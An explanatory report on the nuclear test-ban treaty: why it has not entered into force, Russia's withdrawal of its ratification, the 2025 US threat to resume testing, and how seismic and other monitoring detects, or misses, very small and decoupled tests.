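India had long demanded disarmament, but it also wanted to stay free to test. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who was prime minister for less than two weeks in May 1996, reportedly authorised nuclear tests before he lost a confidence vote. On 8 August Ghose proposed that the treaty enter into force after any 65 ratifications, apparently dropping the demand to tie entry into force to a disarmament timetable. India still would not have signed, but it might have let other states go ahead without it.

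Instead India blocked the text, and then blocked a report on the talks even though it omitted the text. On 22 August the Belgian ambassador, during a speech thanking his colleagues, asked for the draft treaty to be issued as an official conference document, and the president of the conference agreed before anyone could object. Australia took that document to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, and 127 states sponsored its resolution. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that with this entry rule the treaty would never enter into force.

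### The nine that are missing

Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). But the number of ratifications has fallen among the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Indonesia was the last of them to ratify, in February 2012, and Russia has since revoked its ratification.

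| State | Signed? | Stated or likely reason for not ratifying |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
| China | Yes | Says it supports the treaty; probably waiting for the United States |
| Russia | Yes | Wants the same legal position as the United States |
| Israel | Yes | Fears intrusive inspections, especially at its Dimona nuclear site |
| Egypt | Yes | Will not move before Israel |
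| Iran | Yes | Israel and the United States have not ratified; may want to keep its options open |
| India | No | Calls the treaty discriminatory and keeps the option to test |
| Pakistan | No | Will not join before India |
| North Korea | No | Has a growing arsenal and refuses to give up testing |

Several of these governments are waiting for one another. American ratification would remove China and Russia's main excuse for staying out, and might make Israel more likely to ratify. Johnson reports "well-sourced suggestions" that Israel would have ratified years earlier if George W. Bush's administration had not talked it out of it. Egypt and Iran are unlikely to ratify before Israel does. But a government can also cite a rival's absence when it has other reasons for staying out, and nobody can tell whether China is sincere until the United States ratifies. China could also ratify first, as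 Johnson urged in 2009.

India and Pakistan came closest to changing their minds soon after their own tests. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that by October 1998 both had indicated they would sign within about a year. Neither did, and the Senate vote in October 1999 then made it much harder for Washington to press them. The United States had another chance to ask India to sign in the 2008 nuclear trade deal, but the Bush administration, which opposed the test ban treaty, did not make signing it a condition. Johnson also warns that Pakistan may no longer automatically follow India, because it resents being left out of that deal.

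### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then discovered how few Republicans would support the treaty. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting the request, but a small group of Republicans would not agree.

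On 13 October 1999, after a few hurried hearings and 18 hours of debate, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, so the treaty fell 19 votes short. Only four Republicans voted in favour.

Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that a ban would hold back American weapons, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. They pointed out that no monitoring system could detect the smallest tests, and added that Russia might interpret the undefined word "explosion" more loosely than the United States did. Inspections would need votes from 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, a threshold American negotiators had accepted in August 1996 to secure China's signature.

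Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would do little for a country's arsenal. They also argued that the United States had to watch for foreign tests anyway, and would see more with the treaty's monitoring stations and inspectors. This second argument is hard to answer. The first is weaker, because very small tests can still help with warhead safety and reliability, and an American government that abstained from them would give up that benefit.

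The other dispute was about ageing warheads. Stockpile stewardship was only a few years old, and the directors of the weapons laboratories could not promise senators that it would work. That made a permanent treaty look risky. Clinton addressed this with safeguards, including a commitment to consider withdrawing if the government could no longer certify an important type of warhead without testing.

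The argument about reliability has become much weaker since then. Studies by the US National Academies in 2002 and 2012 found that the country could maintain its warheads without test explosions, provided it kept paying for the people and equipment. The argument about cheating has weakened less, and US accusations that Russia and China have conducted small tests have given senators a new reason to vote no.

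The Senate has not voted on the treaty again, mainly because no president has had enough votes to win. Bush opposed the treaty. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but even with 60 Democratic votes he would have needed seven Republicans. He concentrated on New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the test ban. Joe Biden supported it but did not push for a vote that he would probably have lost, and a second defeat might have done more harm than leaving the treaty alone.

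### What already exists

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty's entry into force, and it is still doing that work 30 years later. Its staff in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, numbered 325 at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025. Part of it is in euros, which the total counts at one dollar each. By the end of 2025, the commission had received only about 84 percent of the contributions due for that year, compared with roughly 95 percent the year before.

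Most of the staff work on verification, and above all on the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors. At the end of 2025 it looked like this:

| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground tremors, continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground tremors, on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
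| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Fourteen of the 16 planned laboratories are certified. The network already sends data to the signatories, including those that have not ratified the treaty. China and Israel take part in the organisation's work.

Signatories to the test ban have less reason to ratify it because they get a seat on its Preparatory Commission and access to its monitoring data either way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, would take effect once any 65 states ratified it, so Clinton could warn the Senate in 1997 that the United States would lose posts and influence if it had not ratified by then. The Senate approved that convention just in time. Clinton could not give the same warning about the test ban.

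### What a signature requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. A nuclear test would defeat the purpose of a test ban, as the five recognised nuclear powers said in a joint statement on 15 September 2016. Eight days later the UN Security Council took note of the statement in resolution 2310, which also urged the remaining states to ratify the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a statement by several campaign groups, says that Israel was among the resolution's 42 sponsors. Egypt abstained in the Council vote.

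The resolution did not create a new legal duty. Many Republicans in Congress thought Obama was using it to get round the Senate, and Congress declared in a 2017 defence law that the resolution placed no obligation on the United States. The duty under Article 18 exists independently of the resolution, but a government can renounce it. Bush's administration renounced it for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in a letter to the UN in 2002. It never sent a similar letter about the test ban, although it had no intention of seeking ratification. It is debatable whether such a policy ends the duty without a formal letter.

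Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has ratified a treaty must respect its purpose before it enters into force, as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". No ratifying state has used this condition to justify a nuclear test, but a government could argue that the test ban treaty's 30-year delay releases it from the duty. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty, so they do not have this duty.

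### What is missing

The biggest gap in verification while the treaty is not in force is the lack of on-site inspections. If it were in force, the Executive Council would have to decide on a party's request for an inspection within four days. A team could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres, measuring aftershocks, sampling for radioactive gases and, with further approval, drilling. The inspected state could protect unrelated secrets but could not refuse the inspection. At present, there is no council to order an inspection, and no state has to admit a team. The CTBTO can only rehearse inspections, and it chose Namibia to host its next full exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

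Inspections matter most for very small explosions at known test sites, where distant instruments may show nothing useful. The Arms Control Association argues that without inspections, a government can carry out a forbidden experiment unnoticed or accuse another of doing so, and nobody can establish what happened. Even inspectors might not be able to, since a tiny explosion inside a sealed chamber may leave nothing to find.

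### Ways round the rule

The treaty provides only for conferences at which ratifying states discuss how to speed up its entry into force, and they cannot waive the rule. Bjertén (2025) reports in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* that delegates at the fourteenth conference, in September 2025, described the prospects for entry into force as in jeopardy.

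Willing states could instead apply the treaty provisionally, following its terms among themselves before it enters into force. Austria proposed a clause for this during the negotiations, but the United States objected that inspections would lack full legal force, and the final text did not include the clause. The Vienna Convention still allows provisional application if the negotiating states agree on it in some other way, though India was one of those states and might object.

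Johnson drafted an agreement of this kind in 2009. It would apply all of the treaty except the entry-into-force rule. Ratifying states would be included unless they opted out, and the government of a signatory could opt in without waiting for its legislature. She meant it as a last resort, to be used when only one or two states were still holding out.

Provisional application has a precedent in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied that way for almost half a century. But trade rules are useful to whichever countries adopt them, whereas a test ban is useful mainly if it covers the few countries that might test. In 2009 provisional application could have covered Russia. Today the only nuclear-armed states it would automatically include are Britain, which has no test site, and France, which has dismantled its own. Inspectors would gain no right to visit the test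 sites in Nevada, at Novaya Zemlya or at Lop Nor in China. The plan could also divide the treaty's organisation, which now includes the United States and China along with the other signatories.

Changing the entry rule runs into a similar problem. The treaty's amendment procedure applies only after entry into force, so governments would need a separate agreement. They made one in 1994 to rewrite the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on seabed mining before that convention took effect. If all the states that have ratified the test ban accepted a new rule of, say, 100 ratifications, the treaty would enter into force for them at once.

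Johnson argues that treaties in force tend to attract countries that were reluctant to join. France and China did join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than 20 years after it took effect, but they never joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty. A looser rule for entry into force would probably have been better in 1996, when Russia was willing to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the US Senate had not yet voted on it. Adopting one now would give the treaty legal force mainly among countries that are not going to test.

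In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. This more modest step would directly address the doubts about very small tests. The three governments could arrange it themselves without anyone ratifying the treaty, but they have not done so.

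## What changed when Russia withdrew its ratification and the United States threatened to test?

Russia's legal position changed only slightly when it withdrew its ratification in November 2023, and no country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. But the moratorium is weaker, because Russia's promise not to test holds only while other countries also refrain, and Trump says that Russia and China have already tested in secret.

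### Russia takes back its ratification

Months before Russia withdrew its ratification, Putin said that it would test nuclear weapons if the United States did. In a speech to parliament on 21 February 2023, in which he also suspended Russia's part in New START, he told the defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, to make sure that Russia was ready to test. "Naturally, we will not be the first to do it," he said, according to Interfax's *Russia to test nuclear weapons if U.S. does so*.

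On 5 October, Putin spoke at the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly conference on Russian foreign policy. He said specialists believed a new warhead had to work without fail, but he would not say whether Russia needed tests. He suggested the smaller step of revoking Russia's ratification to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. He said this would be "quite enough", according to TASS's *Russia could revoke its ratification of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*.

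The lower house of Russia's parliament gave its final approval to the law revoking ratification on 18 October 2023, and the upper house approved it on 25 October, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law revoking Russia’s ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023). *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023) gives the votes as 415 to 0 and 156 to 0. Putin signed the law on 2 November.

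The law repeals one article of the act by which Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*, a summary by the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN, notes that the law keeps the parts on cooperation with the treaty's monitoring system. The Kremlin (2023) said the aim was to restore "parity of obligations" with Washington. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov then wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Russia was withdrawing its ratification but remained a signatory and would keep working in the Preparatory Commission. The withdrawal took effect on 3 November, according to the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), the official notice to other governments.

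| | Before November 2023 | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Yes, since 2000 | No |
| Signature | Yes | Yes |
| Seat in the Preparatory Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring stations on Russian soil | About 30, sharing data | About 30, sharing data |
| Declared moratorium | Yes, unless the United States tests | Yes, with a condition that Putin has since widened |
| Legal basis of the duty not to test | Ratification | Signature |

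The war in Ukraine explains the timing of Russia's withdrawal better than the imbalance Russia complained about. The imbalance was real, since the US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, but it mattered little in practice while the treaty was not in force, and Russia had put up with it for 23 years. Ted Richard, an American military lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *An Assessment of Russia’s Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2024) that Moscow wanted to frighten Western governments out of supporting Ukraine. He thought the decision changed "little in practical reality".

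Most specialists doubted that Russia had withdrawn its ratification to prepare for a test. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reasoned in The Moscow Times' *Why Russia Deratifying Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Doesn’t Mean Imminent Disaster* (2023) that a government planning to test would have left the treaty completely. His reasoning is persuasive for 2023 but less reassuring about later years, because Russia can still leave.

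### Does Russia still have a duty not to test?

Russia almost certainly still has an interim duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the test ban treaty's purpose. Koplow (2023), in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*, notes that neither the treaty nor the convention provides for withdrawing a ratification in this way. The UN has occasionally let states do so with other treaties. A state that withdraws its ratification with the UN's acceptance remains a signatory and therefore still has the interim duty.

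Russia's duty would end if it announced that it will not join the treaty. Koplow thinks revoking the ratification is unlikely to count as such an announcement, because Putin said he wanted parity with the United States, which has the duty too. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, holds that a state normally has to declare such an intention openly and unambiguously. Lavrov's letter instead confirmed Russia's signature.

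However, Russia's ways out of the duty have changed. It can no longer cite undue delay in the treaty's entry into force, because Article 18 offers that excuse only to states that have ratified, but it can now end the duty by announcing that it will not join. That would be a fairly small step for a government that has already withdrawn its ratification.

George W. Bush's administration never formally renounced the duty, partly because it did not want to encourage others to do the same, according to an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The analysis suggests that Bush's opposition to the treaty may have been enough to end the duty, and that Obama's support then restored it. If so, a new president can end or restore the duty, and other governments cannot be sure when it applies.

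### "On an equal basis"

Trump made his announcement on social media on 29 October 2025, Washington time (30 October in South Korea, where he was about to meet Xi Jinping). "Because of other countries testing programs", he wrote, he had told the Department of War (his name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He said the process would "begin immediately".

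The post had an obvious problem, which *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), a podcast on arms control, discussed a few days later. The Defense Department tests missiles, but the Energy Department is responsible for explosive tests of warheads. Putin had also just announced successful trials of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Neither trial involved a nuclear explosion. Lewis first guessed that Trump wanted to respond with missile tests, but the United States already conducts those regularly.

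Senior officials gave different explanations over the next four days:

| Speaker | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | 30 October | The arsenal works, but "sometimes you've got to test it" |
| Pete Hegseth, secretary of defense | 31 October | "Resuming testing" is responsible, and the military will work with the Energy Department |
| Chris Wright, energy secretary | 2 November | The tests are "non-critical explosions" of a weapon's other parts |
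| Trump, in a CBS interview | 2 November | The United States will test because Russia and China test secretly |

Energy Secretary Wright gave the most specific explanation, and his department would have to carry out any explosive test. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that when a television host asked whether people in Nevada should expect a mushroom cloud, Wright answered "no worries about that". On his account, Trump had ordered only subcritical experiments, which were already routine. Trump's own interview suggested otherwise, and he can overrule Wright.

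"Equal basis" could also mean something between Wright's experiments and a large explosion. The tests Washington accuses Russia and China of conducting are very small. If the United States matched them, it would break the zero-yield standard, but people outside the test site wouldn't notice the explosions.

### Putin asks for proposals

Putin discussed the American announcement with his Security Council on 5 November 2025, partly on camera. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, wanted to begin preparing for "full-scale nuclear tests immediately", according to Mediazona's *Strategic bureaucratese* (2025). The Altoona Mirror's *Putin tells officials to submit plans for resuming nuclear tests* (2025) reports that Belousov said the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya was ready to resume testing quickly. But Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, said preparations would take between several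 months and several years, so Russia would lose time if it waited for the United States to explain its announcement.

Other officials were more cautious. Sergei Shoigu, the council's secretary, said American plans were not entirely clear, and the head of the foreign intelligence service said diplomats had asked Washington what Trump meant, according to TASS's *Preparations for nuclear tests, US actions*. The head of the security service asked for more time. Putin told the agencies to find out what the Americans intended and to submit proposals on the "possible start" of work to prepare for tests, but he neither approved nor rejected Belousov's idea.

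Some news reports overstated this as an order to prepare tests. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Oct. 31–Nov. 7, 2025* (2025) called the debate "clearly orchestrated", and the Kremlin does not usually broadcast real disagreements. Putin could look ready to test while leaving the decision open. The next day his spokesman said Washington had not responded, according to TASS's *Russia receives no US response to Putin's statements at Security Council meeting*.

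### No test by the end of 2026

More than a year after Trump's post, no government has announced a nuclear test. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association said no state was openly violating the treaty and nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations against Russia and China. In November Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the newspaper Kommersant that the worldwide pause still held, according to a summary by the Russian agency Sputnik. He warned that if one major power resumed testing, other countries would probably follow or test for the first time.

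The US Energy Department has kept to experiments without a nuclear yield. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the department's chemical explosion in Nevada in September 2026 imitated a decoupled nuclear test, the kind that American officials suspect China of conducting. The department carried out a similar explosion in October 2023, within hours of a vote in the Russian parliament on revoking Russia's ratification.

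Congress has left the president room to order a test. Dina Titus, a Democratic congresswoman from Nevada, responded to Trump's post with a bill to ban explosive tests, but it would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses to become law. The old statutory ban still has an exception that applies when another country tests. Congress could, however, refuse to pay for a test.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026 had no power to stop a test either. It works by consensus, so any of the five recognised nuclear powers could block a text it disliked. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the General Assembly that August that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

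The lack of a test so far does not prove that Trump has dropped the idea. If a full test takes 24 to 36 months to prepare and work had begun on the day of his post, it would happen between October 2027 and October 2028.

### How "only if others do" works

A promise to test only if others do can hold for a long time, because each rival knows what it would lose by testing. The United States knows that its first explosion would free Russia to test. But the government that made the promise also judges whether others have tested.

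A simple model helps to show where this can go wrong. Suppose a government ends its restraint when

p × L > C

where p is the probability, in its own view, that a rival is testing, L is what it expects to lose by holding back if the rival is, and C is the cost of breaking its own moratorium. If a rival openly explodes a large device, p rises to nearly 1 within hours, and everyone can see why. A suspected test of a few kilograms is different. Distant instruments may never settle whether it happened, so p depends on secret intelligence and on how much the government distrusts its rival. L should be small, since such a test teaches little, and a government thinking only about its security ought to want strong evidence before it responded.

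Accusing another country of a violation can also lower C, whether or not the violation happened, because a government expects less blame for responding to a violation than for breaking a moratorium unprovoked. In 1961, for example, Khrushchev planned to blame the imperialists for tests he had already decided on.

Together, the Russian and American conditions for testing could lead to a series of tests. The US government says that Russia and China have conducted tests too small for outsiders to confirm, so Trump can treat his condition as met whenever he likes. If he then ordered an explosion in Nevada, he would meet Putin's condition too, even if the original accusation was wrong. China could cite the American test to justify its own, India could cite China's, and each government could claim to have kept its word.

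Putin's condition for resuming tests has also become broader. In February 2023 he mentioned only an American test. In November 2025 he recalled having said "the United States or other state parties to the relevant treaty", according to Xinhua's *Putin* (2025). TASS reported a wider version from the same meeting, in which Russia would keep to its obligations as long as all other countries refrained from testing. Taken literally, that version would release Russia if North Korea tested. The Associated Press' *Putin tells officials to submit plans for possibly resuming nuclear tests* (2025) describes the condition as only an American test. This vagueness makes it harder for other countries to know which actions would end Russian restraint.

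Governments have often continued a moratorium after the condition for ending it was met. Clinton kept his after China tested in 1993, and the recognised nuclear powers did not resume testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Those moratoria allowed a government to test if others did, but did not commit it to doing so. Putin has gone further by saying that Russia "will" test if the United States does. This may deter Washington more effectively, but he would find it embarrassing to do nothing if the United States tested.

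Russia has already ended one promise of this type. After its treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, it said it would not deploy such missiles in any region before the Americans did. In APLN's *Unpacking Russia's De-Ratification of the CTBT*, Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian security researcher, compared that pledge with the one on testing when describing how restraint could continue without a treaty. But in August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said it no longer felt bound by the missile pledge, citing American deployments. NATO governments had thought all along that Russia was the first to deploy such a missile, so the two sides never agreed on whether the condition was met.

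### What a test in Nevada would take

The usual estimate of 24 to 36 months is for a fully instrumented test meant to answer a question about an existing warhead. In a 2017 plan, the National Nuclear Security Administration also estimated that a simple explosion would take six to ten months to prepare if the government waived some of its rules, and that a test to develop a new capability would take about five years.

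Most of that time goes to preparing the site and instruments rather than the bomb. Crews have to drill or refit a shaft several hundred metres deep, lower the device with its instruments, run cables to recording stations and fill the hole so that radioactive gas cannot escape. The instruments must capture their data in a tiny fraction of a second before the explosion destroys them. Few people still working at the laboratories have done any of this. A simple explosion could come much sooner because it would skip most of the measurements, but its main purpose would be political, since scientists would learn little beyond whether the device worked.

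The cost would depend on how much of this capability the government wanted to rebuild. In the mid-1990s, when experienced crews were still available, it set aside $196 million for one year of readiness. Inflation alone would roughly double that figure today. A very small test might be cheaper and faster, because the laboratories could probably use the tunnels where they already carry out subcritical experiments.

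China and Russia may be able to prepare a test faster than the United States. Kuramitsu reported in 2023 that satellite images showed construction at all three countries' test sites. The construction does not prove that any of them plans to test, since subcritical experiments also need tunnels and buildings. But if Belousov was right about how ready Novaya Zemlya is, Russia could prepare while the United States was still drilling and test soon after it did.

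### Who would gain from new tests?

Supporters of resuming tests argue that the United States is keeping a rule that its rivals break. In *Alleged Russian Violations of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Make New Case*, Bromund (2019) used American intelligence about Russia to argue that the United States should withdraw from the treaty, though he admitted that nobody could be certain of a violation. The fairness argument is reasonable if the accusations are true, but copying the tests would not necessarily help. The United States would gain only the modest benefits of very small experiments and would free others to conduct larger ones.

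A second argument for testing is about reliability. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, wrote that the United States should test new weapons in the real world and not only with computer models. The laboratories have not asked for a test, although an explosion would be the most direct evidence that a new design works. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites Charlie Nakhleh of Los Alamos, who said in 2021 that even the W93, a new warhead for submarines, could enter service without a nuclear test. Testing would also help the laboratories train a generation of designers who have never seen one of their weapons explode, but it would be an expensive way to train them.

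The first Trump administration considered a nuclear test partly to push China into arms control talks. But China had carried out only 45 tests, and a new American test would give it an excuse to carry out more, so Beijing probably would not treat one as pressure.

The strongest argument against resumption is that the United States would learn less than its rivals. It has conducted about 23 times as many tests as China:

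1,054 ÷ 45 ≈ 23

The United States also has decades of measurements to check its computer models against. China could use new tests to develop smaller or more efficient warheads than its existing data supports. India would have even more to learn, since its own scientists have argued over whether the thermonuclear device it tested in 1998 worked properly. The experts Losey interviewed also said that new tests could help rivals catch up. Russia is a partial exception because it has already conducted 715 tests.

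North Korea and Pakistan could also test more freely if the large powers resumed testing, because those powers would have trouble asking the Security Council to punish either country. The United States could not control how many countries followed it or how large their tests were. This risk seems much greater than any advantage Russia or China could get from explosions too small to detect.

Washington has also been trying to learn more about what China is doing. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, October 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The following month, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported consultations among the nuclear powers. Visits to the test sites at Lop Nor and in Nevada could make new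 small experiments harder to hide, though they would not expose every past one. The United States could ask for these visits without first breaking its own moratorium.

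## Can anyone tell whether very small tests are taking place?

Monitors can detect a nuclear test of more than about 500 tons almost anywhere. Whether they can detect a smaller one depends on where it takes place and how hard the tester tries to hide it. No remote sensor can reliably detect an explosion of a few kilograms. The tests that the United States accuses China and Russia of conducting fall in this range below 500 tons. The best-documented case is a faint tremor in western China on 22 June 2020, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether it was a nuclear explosion.

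### How the sensors work

The International Monitoring System uses four kinds of sensor. Two of them, hydroacoustic and infrasound, mainly cover explosions at sea and in the air. Sound travels so far through the ocean that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough for the whole world. Only radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, and they can do so only if radioactive material escapes from the test. The material most likely to leak from an underground test is xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks.

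Monitors detect underground tests mainly with seismometers. Many stations are arrays of several instruments spaced apart. Combining their recordings strengthens a signal relative to random noise by up to the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 of them can give a fourfold gain. In the process described in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), software compares the average ground motion over a short interval with the average over a longer one and flags any sudden jump. It then searches for a single place and time that would explain the jumps at several stations, and analysts check the result.

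The method works well for moderate tremors. When tremors of magnitude 4.0 and 4.2 shook Iran on 5 October 2024, the CTBTO had data from more than 25 stations and found that both matched earlier earthquakes in the area.

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and produces mostly compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Strong compressional waves with weak shear waves therefore suggest an explosion. But earthquakes send out waves unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction can record weak shear waves from an ordinary earthquake. Analysts can correct for this if they have stations on several sides.

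A chemical explosion can produce the same pattern, but most mine blasts are recognisable because miners set off a long series of small charges instead of one big one. According to the National Research Council, this typically makes the signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size.

### How small is too small?

The CTBTO puts its detection level at about 500 tons, or roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). This is a cautious figure. The National Research Council calculated that the primary seismic stations working in 2007 had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in hard rock, on average across Asia, Europe and North Africa, where seismic waves travel well. The two figures probably differ partly because identifying the cause of a tremor takes more data than detecting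 it.

A government that wants to cheat needs a low chance of detection. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping the same stations, it would have to stay below about 35 tons. Its luck would also run out with repetition. If each test has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that n tests all do is

P = 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 73 percent for three tests and 35 percent for ten. Designers usually need several tests to trust a new weapon, so these odds should worry a government planning a whole programme more than one that needs a single answer.

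Detection is much better at known test sites, because analysts can use a recording of an earlier event there as a template and search new data for the same pattern, even when noise nearly hides it. Kitov reports that this lowers the detection threshold about tenfold, though the new event has to be close to the old one, sometimes within a few kilometres. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that two experts at the Livermore laboratory wrote in 2020 that templates might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

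### What a cavity does to the signal

Decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal, worried American officials from 1959 onwards, but countries have tried it in very few nuclear tests. In 1966 the United States exploded a 380-ton device called Sterling in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across at Azgir in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small for an explosion of that size, and it weakened the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Kitov writes that the cavity hid this test from seismologists outside the Soviet Union, but the National Research Council reports that stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

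For hard rock the only measurements come from chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons, which gave factors of 20 to 40. The apparent yield is the real yield divided by the factor, so a 300-ton explosion in salt would look like one of about 4 tons:

300 t ÷ 70 ≈ 4.3 t

| Setting | Factor | Apparent yield of a 300-ton explosion | Approximate magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device packed tightly in rock | 1 | 300 tons | 3.9 |
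| Cavity in hard rock | 20 | 15 tons | 2.6 |
| Cavity in hard rock | 40 | 7.5 tons | 2.3 |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | 4.3 tons | 2.1 |

The magnitudes use the National Research Council's formula for hard rock that carries waves well.

The hard-rock rows apply to China's test site at Lop Nor. China's known underground tests there were in granite and other rock, and the National Research Council found that the site lacks thick salt deep underground. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the site geologically suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a tester needs the salt to be thick and deep.

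Digging the cavity would be a substantial job. A one-kiloton explosion needs a sphere about 25 metres in radius, and the volume needed is proportional to the yield. A 300-ton explosion would need about 20,000 cubic metres, or eight Olympic swimming pools, and the tester would have to dispose of some 50,000 tonnes of granite without attracting attention. The rock around a decoupled explosion also does not melt, so radioactive gas is more likely to leak through its cracks. The National Research Council thought a careful cheat would count on reducing the seismic signal by a factor of only 10 to 20 in hard rock and would stay below 500 tons.

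### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The United States made its accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that China was preparing tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He did not give a yield for the 2020 test, though some reports, including *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), conflate the two claims.

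His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later he was more careful and called it "a probable explosion", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He also said the signal came from a single blast, unlike a typical mine explosion.

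China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. China's ambassador in Geneva said the country had never violated the treaty.

On 6 February the CTBTO's Floyd said that its network had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time. On 17 February Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", both far below 500 tons, and that this data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, since a tremor can be too weak to classify, but the first sounded much more like a denial.

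NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, also detected the signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same when the data comes from "a single high-quality station", and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". It put the apparent yield at 3 to 15 tons, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026).

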